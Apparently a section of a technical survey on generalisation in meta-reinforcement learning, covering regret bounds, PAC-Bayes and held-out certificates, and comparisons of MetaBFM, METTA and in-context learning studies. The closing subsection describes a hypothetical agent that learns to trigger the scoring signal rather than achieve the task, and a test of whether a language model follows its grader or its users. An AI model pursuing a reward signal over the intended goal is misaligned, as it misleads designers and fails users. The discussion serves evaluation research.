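$\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the average squared distance between the tasks' optimal policies and the single policy that minimises this average. $A_{\max}$ limits how much better or worse an action can be than the policy's average, and $\nu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. The training error shrinks as the number of updates grows, if a small gradient implies a nearly optimal starting point. Each update draws a new task, so the number of updates is also the number of training tasks.

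More training therefore cannot remove the second term. In the door game with one opening, $\gamma = 0$ and $A_{\max} = \nu_{\min} = 1$. The best-placed policy opens every door equally often, and if KL divergence is used as the squared distance, $\mathrm{Var}(p) = \ln 10$. The second term is then 4.6, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1.

The penalty is part of the reason. The theorem sets $c = 2$ here. Even if the data reveal the value of every door, the adapted policy opens the prize door with probability only

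$$\frac{e^{1/2}}{e^{1/2} + 9} \approx 0.155.$$

After ten rounds of adaptation, the probability is 0.94. Xu and Zhu prove that, with exact values, no round lowers the return in any task that meets their assumptions, whatever the training distribution. Their theory does not account for errors in estimating $Q^{\pi_\theta}$ from a limited number of episodes, which caused the earlier gradient rule for the doors to fail.

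Xu and Zhu checked the bound on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They used two distributions of 20 tasks each, in which a cell contained a hole with probability 0.3 or 0.1. After one adaptation, the shortfall was below the bound in both cases and close to it for one choice of distance. They set the training error to zero when calculating the bound, and in the experiments they used penalty weights of 0.5 or less, much smaller than the theorem prescribes. On simulated walking robots, their method earned about 25% more reward than other gradient-based methods in two of four problems.

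### A second attempt at the binary strings

These results are consistent with the earlier lower bound for tasks defined by binary strings, because that bound applies to a single attempt at a task. For strings of 20 digits, reducing the expected regret of that attempt to 0.1 took about 1.7 million training tasks. With several attempts at the same task, an untrained agent can try one of the two final actions and switch if it isn't rewarded. When misreadings are negligible, its total regret over all episodes averages 0.5. Over five episodes that is 0.1 per episode with no training tasks, although the first attempt is still no better than a coin toss.

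The bounds in this section would not predict such low regret. With $2^{20}$ equally likely strings, both $M$ and $C$ are around a million. But the agent does not need to know which string it faces, because in every task either "always take the first action" or "always take the second" is right. Ye and colleagues point out that PCE collects policies while their bound counts tasks, so the bound might be improved. The distinction makes no difference for the ten doors, because every task needs its own policy.

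The lower bound limits identify-then-commit at the commit step. Identification is easy because every episode reveals the string, whatever the agent does. But to commit, the agent must already know which action is right for that string, and learning this for every string requires many training tasks. An agent that can retry doesn't need this knowledge, provided it sees its reward and the task stays the same. Retrying doesn't help in the latent MDPs of the background section, because they draw a new task for every episode.

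## Estimating the gap in practice

Many of the earlier bounds are little help in predicting how much reward a trained agent will earn in new tasks, because they contain quantities that nobody can measure, such as the mutual information between a network's weights and its training tasks. In practice, a designer can either compute a PAC-Bayes certificate from the training tasks or hold some tasks out of training and test the agent on them.

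### Certificates from the training tasks

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound applies to an agent whose meta-parameter is partly random. Before seeing any training tasks, the designer chooses a prior distribution $P_0$ over meta-parameters. This prior has nothing to do with which tasks are likely. It is a guess about where training will end up. Training then produces a learned distribution $P_n$, and the agent draws a new $\theta$ from it for each task. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and new tasks come from the training distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

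$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_n}\left[J_p(\theta)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_n}\left[J_n(\theta)\right] - \sqrt{\frac{D(P_n\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state this bound with losses in place of returns. The designer can calculate or estimate every term on the right-hand side after training, so it provides a certificate, a guaranteed minimum for the average return on new tasks.

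The proof is close to that of the mutual-information bound:

1. *One fixed rule.* Choose $\theta$ before drawing the tasks, and let $\Delta$ be its gap on the sample. The average of $e^{2n\Delta^2}$ over all samples is at most $2\sqrt{n}$.
2. *A random rule from the prior.* The same limit holds if $\theta$ comes from $P_0$, because the prior does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average of $e^{2n\Delta^2}$ over the prior exceeds $2\sqrt{n}/\delta$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples.
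3. *The learned distribution.* The Donsker-Varadhan inequality carries this limit over to $P_n$ at the cost of the divergence, so $2n\,\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\Delta^2] \le D(P_n\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$. The square of the average gap is no larger than the average of the squares, and the bound follows.

If the prior equalled the average of the learned distributions over all possible samples, the average divergence would be exactly $I(\theta; M_{1:n})$. The certificate is therefore a version of the earlier bound for the one sample the designer has.

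Suppose there are 100 training tasks, the divergence is 5 and the confidence is 95%. Then $\ln(2\sqrt{100}/0.05) \approx 5.99$, and the margin is $\sqrt{10.99/200} \approx 0.23$. If an agent's average training return is 0.90, the lower bound on its expected return in new tasks is 0.67.

A divergence of 5 is small for a neural network. If the prior and the learned distribution are both normal with the same standard deviation in every weight, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so a divergence of 5 puts the means about 3.2 standard deviations apart across all the weights. If training moved each of 10,000 weights by one standard deviation, the divergence would be 5,000, and a margin of 0.23 would take about 46,000 tasks. More noise in the weights reduces the divergence but may also lower the agent's reward. Without noise, the learned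 distribution is a single point and its divergence from a normal prior is infinite.

A better prior also reduces the divergence. The designer can train on half of the tasks, centre the prior on the result, and compute the certificate from the other half. This is not worthwhile in the example with a divergence of 5, because even a divergence of zero would give a margin of 0.24 with the remaining 50 tasks. It could be the only way to get a useful certificate for the network with a divergence of 5,000.

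### Certificates from tasks kept out of training

If the agent never trains on 50 of the tasks, Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average return on them. Only overestimates matter here, so the one-sided version is enough:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 50}} \approx 0.17.$$

The two-sided version from the background section would give 0.19. No prior is necessary, the weights can be fixed, and network size makes no difference.

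The PAC-Bayes margin for 100 training tasks also happens to be 0.17 when the divergence is zero. Any positive divergence makes it wider than the margin from a test on 50 new tasks, and with a divergence of 5, matching that test takes 189 training tasks. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when tasks are so scarce that the agent needs all of them for training. In the ten-door game, training on 50 tasks instead of 100 makes almost no difference, because the chance that a new task's door is missing from the sample is only 0.5%.

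The test becomes less reliable if the designer also uses it to make choices. Picking the best of 20 agents on the same 50 tasks raises the margin to 0.24, because the highest score is probably partly luck. Neither method accounts for a change in the task distribution.

### What two published methods certify

Zhang and colleagues apply PAC-Bayes to lifelong reinforcement learning, in which an agent meets one task after another. Their algorithm, EPIC, keeps a distribution over policy weights. After every batch of $b$ tasks, it updates this distribution by maximising return minus a PAC-Bayes penalty, and moves the prior towards the updated distribution. Each batch tests a policy learned from earlier batches, so its loss is measured on new tasks. But the theorem bounds the average loss over all the policies learned along the way, and the latest policy could be worse than that average.

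With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the margin for $n$ tasks is the sum of two terms. At 95% confidence, one of them is

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 40}{n}}.$$

For the recommended batch size of 25 and a stream of 2,000 tasks, this is $0.43H$, or 43% of the highest possible return. Bringing it down to 10% would take about 37,000 tasks. The proof treats each batch as a single observation, so 2,000 tasks count as only 80.

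The other term replaces the divergence with an upper bound containing $1/\sqrt{s_{\min}}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability that any of the learned distributions assigns to any event. The practical version of EPIC uses normal distributions, which assign arbitrarily small probabilities to some events, so $s_{\min}$ is zero and the term is infinite. A bound that kept the actual divergence would avoid this.

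The experiments support EPIC as a training method. On streams of 1,000 or 2,000 tasks, such as controlling simulated robots with different gravity or body parts, it achieved higher rewards than earlier methods in most cases. Adding the penalty raised the reward and made training more stable. The reward also depended on how fast the prior moved. For a simulated cheetah with altered body parts, the final reward was 162 at a speed of 0.84, 192 at 0.90 and 174 at 0.94.

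In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) present PB-SAC, an algorithm that trains in a single MDP and gives a narrower certificate, which covers only new trajectories in that same MDP. If the prize is always behind door 4 during training, PB-SAC could certify a return close to 1 for a policy that always opens door 4, but the policy's return on a new task would be 0.1.

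Within one MDP, the difficulty is that successive steps depend on each other. Zitouni and colleagues handle this with the mixing time $\tau$, roughly the number of steps until the agent's current state has little to do with where it started. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the margin for $m$ trajectories is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{m(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\left(D(P_m\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)},$$

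where $P_m$ is the distribution learned from those trajectories. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, long episodes, 100 trajectories, a divergence of 5 and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.5 for $\tau = 10$ and 65 for $\tau = 1{,}000$. The highest possible return is 100. Nobody knows $\tau$ for a simulated robot, so PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. An estimate that is too low makes the certificate overconfident.

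On four simulated robots, PB-SAC recomputed its certificate every 20,000 steps and earned about as much reward as SAC, the standard algorithm it builds on. For the cheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and tightened as performance improved. When Zitouni and colleagues fixed $\tau$ at values from 1 to 1,000, the certificates remained meaningful even when $\tau$ was probably much too high.

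These certificates have a weakness in how they treat importance weights. PB-SAC collects trajectories with the average policy and reweights each one by how likely it is under the policies drawn from the learned distribution. The proof assumes that changing step $h$ of a trajectory changes its weighted return by at most $\gamma^{h-1}R$, but a single different action can change the weight of the whole trajectory. In a ten-step episode with a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, changing the last action could reduce the weight from 1 to 0. The weighted return would then fall by 9.6, while the proof allows a change of at most 0.91. The bound is therefore doubtful when the weights vary much, although it is sound if they all equal 1.

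### Reading a held-out test

Test tasks can be new in different ways. In Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark from the section on fixed datasets, a task family is a kind of manipulation, such as pushing an object, and its parameters include the positions of the object and the goal. ML1 tests new goal positions in a family seen in training, while ML10 and ML45 each test five families that were absent from training.

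The bounds for a single distribution apply when new parameter values are drawn in the same way as in training. New families shift the distribution, and they also provide far fewer independent samples than tasks. Suppose a test uses five families with 100 goals each. Treating the 500 tasks as independent samples gives a margin of 0.05, but for estimating performance in a sixth family there are only five samples, and the margin is 0.55. Even that margin assumes that the five families were drawn at random.

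Researchers should also report the return for each adaptation episode separately. For example, in the ten-door game, the agent might open one door per episode while the prize stays behind the same door for ten episodes. The table includes an agent that can read a note naming the right door.

| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 5 | Episode 10 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a random door, no memory | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
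| Rules out empty doors, then repeats the prize door | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Reads the note, no memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last agent has the highest return but does not adapt. A rising curve is evidence of adaptation, but a high flat curve could come from very fast adaptation within the first episode or from a task that requires no adaptation. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a baseline that cannot adapt, such as the same agent with its memory erased or a single policy trained on all the tasks. Two studies from late 2026 show how much these details matter.

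### MetaBFM: new variations but not new families

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026, introduces MetaBFM, an agent that combines meta-reinforcement learning with a behaviour foundation model, which learns from experience without rewards. The model represents each state by features $x(s)$, under the assumption that any reward function is approximately $x(s)\cdot z$ for some vector $z$, and trains a policy for many values of $z$. In a new task, the agent uses linear regression to estimate $z$ from the rewards it receives, then follows the corresponding policy.

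The designer can choose between three modes after training. In reward-following mode, MetaBFM acts like an ordinary meta-trained agent with memory. In inference mode, it estimates $z$. In exploration mode, it looks for states it has not visited in earlier episodes. According to the study, choosing a mode may require validation tasks, which could not then serve as the final test.

One experiment trained the agent on 10,000 versions of a simulated walker that differed in body shape, joints, motors and friction. The agent had two episodes with each body and was rewarded only for walking forwards. The test used bodies from a separate pool of 1,000. When the task was still to walk forwards, reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-reinforcement learning, and inference mode did clearly worse. When the task was to walk backwards, crouch or walk in a crouch, the ordinary agent did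 not respond to the new rewards. Inference mode kept improving for many more episodes than the two it had in training.

A navigation test with hidden wind and hidden goals gave a similar result. Training included goals in only three quarters of a circle. MetaBFM nearly matched the ordinary agent on new goals in those three quarters, and its inference mode did much better than the ordinary agent on goals in the missing quarter. Although it was trained with three episodes, it took more than 20 to reach its best performance there, and reporting only the first few would have missed most of the gain.

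On Meta-World, MetaBFM was almost perfect in six ML1 problems with new goal positions. On ML45, it trained on 45 families with 100 goals each and matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on those families. On the five held-out families, its success rate was close to zero in both reward-following and inference mode. With suitable settings, inference mode improved on the training families over 25 episodes, but its success rate on the held-out families stayed near zero at every setting.

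A further test suggests a reason. In all 50 environments, the researchers replaced the usual reward with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point near places the agent had visited while exploring. Inference mode again kept improving well beyond two episodes, while the other modes succeeded about as often as chance. The agent can therefore work out an unfamiliar goal if it has already practised the movements. The held-out families probably require movements it never learned, and it cannot gain them by estimating $z$ more accurately. The evidence is limited because the published average for this test combines 45 familiar environments with only five new ones, and all the Meta-World results come from a single training run.

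### METTA: success in new families

A month earlier, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, reported success rates above 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 percentage points higher than the other methods they tested. The offline temporal-consistency method described above had reached 15% and 24%.

METTA has two kinds of memory. The memory for the current episode is itself a small neural network, which the agent trains as it acts. At each step, the agent turns its latest observation into an input $u$ and a target $v$, and adjusts the weights $W$ of the memory network $g_W$ by

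$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W\,\tfrac12\left\|g_W(u) - v\right\|^2.$$

Meta-training determines how observations become inputs and targets, and therefore what the memory learns to store. When an episode ends, the agent saves a short summary and resets the small network. In later episodes, it uses attention to retrieve useful information from these summaries. Attending to a few summaries takes much less computation than attending to every past step.

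The benefit is clearest in a maze where the only reward is at a hidden goal. Najar and colleagues trained on 100 combinations of start and goal and tested on 24 others. The table compares METTA's exploration with that of TrMRL and ECET, two transformer-based agents. The overlap is the number of cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number visited in either.

| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps until the goal or the time limit |
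|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 79% | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 100% | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 94% | 427 |

TrMRL visited the same cells in every episode, so its exploration did not adapt. METTA varied its search more, but its episodes still overlapped a good deal.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies use the name ML45 and the same split into 45 training and five test families, but they set the agent different problems.

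| | MetaBFM | METTA |
|---|---|---|
| Goal position on ML45 | Hidden | Visible |
| What the agent can carry over to the next episode | The family and the goal | The family, since goals and objects may change |
| Episodes per task in training | 2 | 5 |
| Steps per episode | 250 | 500 |
| Training runs | 1 | 5 |
| Success in new families | Near zero | Above 50% |

The visible goal is the most obvious reason for the different results. Like the note in the door game, it removes much of what the agent would otherwise have to discover. A robot that can see where an object should go may be able to use general skills, such as gripping and pushing, in a family it has never encountered. MetaBFM has to discover both what to do and where to do it.

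METTA's ablation tests, which remove one part of the agent at a time, fit this explanation. On ML10, switching off the updates to the small network made little difference. Najar and colleagues suggest this is because the goal is visible and the family is easy to recognise. On ML1 pushing tasks, where the goal is hidden, the same change greatly reduced success in the first episode, and the agent had not caught up with the full version after 25 episodes. Without the summaries of earlier episodes, METTA still succeeded in about 30% of attempts on ML10's new families, so much of its success there does not depend on learning from one episode to the next. Testing an agent with neither kind of memory would show how much depends on adaptation of any sort.

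The visible goal cannot fully explain METTA's advantage, because the methods it outperformed also had access to the goal. The type of memory mattered too. When Najar and colleagues replaced the small network with either of two other recurrent designs, the agent learned the training families just as well but did substantially worse on the new ones, a difference that training success alone would not have revealed.

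The studies also used different simulators, robot arms and training methods, so comparing their results directly cannot show which agent is better. A better test would run both agents with the goal hidden and again with it visible. Until someone does this, METTA's result is evidence of transfer to five new families when the goal is known, but not that an agent can discover both the goal and the required skill.

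### Variety as well as number

MetaBFM trained on 4,500 combinations of family and goal, drawn from only 45 families. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separate the number of tasks from their variety in a much simpler problem. A transformer sees up to 50 examples of a linear function and predicts its value at a new input. Each task is a vector of ten weights, a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The training tasks all lie within a certain angle of one fixed point, while the test tasks can lie anywhere on the sphere.

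When the angle was less than about 120°, the transformers predicted well for new tasks inside the training region and poorly outside it. Beyond about 120°, they predicted almost equally well everywhere, including for tasks on the opposite side of the sphere. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135°. It stayed near 120° for transformers with two, three or ten layers, and for functions with different numbers of weights.

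The share of possible tasks included in training therefore does not determine the threshold. A region of 120° covers 75% of the sphere with three weights and 94% with ten. With ten weights, a region of 105° was not enough, even though it covers 78%. Total variation depends only on this share, so a bound based on it would not predict a change at the same angle in both cases.

The success outside the training region also shows that the transformer was not Bayes-optimal for its training distribution. A Bayes-optimal predictor gives probability zero to every task outside the region, so when it faces one, it can at best choose the closest task inside, like the agent whose belief excluded six of the ten doors. Above the threshold, the transformers behaved more like ordinary least squares, a general method that makes no assumption about where the weights lie. Below it, the more specialised transformers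 did better than least squares when they had only a few examples from a familiar region, but they performed poorly elsewhere.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 along with the angle, training 480 models. Models trained on too few tasks did poorly even inside the training region, and those trained on many similar tasks did well only inside it. Only models trained on enough tasks spread over a wide enough region did well everywhere. Adding goals to the same 45 families is like adding points within a narrow region of the sphere. The analogy is loose, because nobody has a natural measure of the angle between opening a drawer and pushing a block. Prediction is also easier than control, and transformers trained on linear functions have failed under other shifts, such as a change in the kind of function.

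A similar problem arises with language-model agents. The 2026 work on cross-episode training mentioned in the background section tests a model on games that were absent from its training, such as Mastermind. Each game is a separate family, so even many rounds of Mastermind test the model on only one new family. The model was also very probably trained on text about Mastermind before its reinforcement learning began. A fair baseline is therefore the same model without the meta-training, playing the same number of episodes. Erasing the model's record of earlier episodes would then show how much of its success comes from experience in the new game and how much from prior knowledge.

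### What return cannot show

Even a large and well-designed test measures only return. Suppose that in every door game a light comes on when the scoring program records that the agent has found the prize. One agent has learned to look for the prize, and another has learned to make the light come on. As long as the light and the prize go together, both earn the same return in every training and held-out task. The designer could not tell which agent they have by adding more tasks of the same kind or by tightening the certificate. In a house with a faulty light switch, the second agent might never look for the prize.

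To tell the two agents apart, an evaluator needs a test in which their aims lead to different behaviour. In the door game, the evaluator could rewire the light so that it comes on at an empty door. Once the agent has opened both that door and the prize door, its next choice shows whether it was looking for the light or the prize. With a language model, the evaluator could teach it that its grader and its users want different things, and then see whose wishes it follows.

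Varied training tasks may make the problem worse. If the same light signals success in many different games, trying to turn it on works in all of them, while looking for a hidden prize works only in some. Training on varied tasks could then teach an agent to pursue the signal instead of the task, even as it helps the agent earn reward in unfamiliar tasks. That agent would appear to generalise very well on a held-out test where reward always matches what the designer wants.
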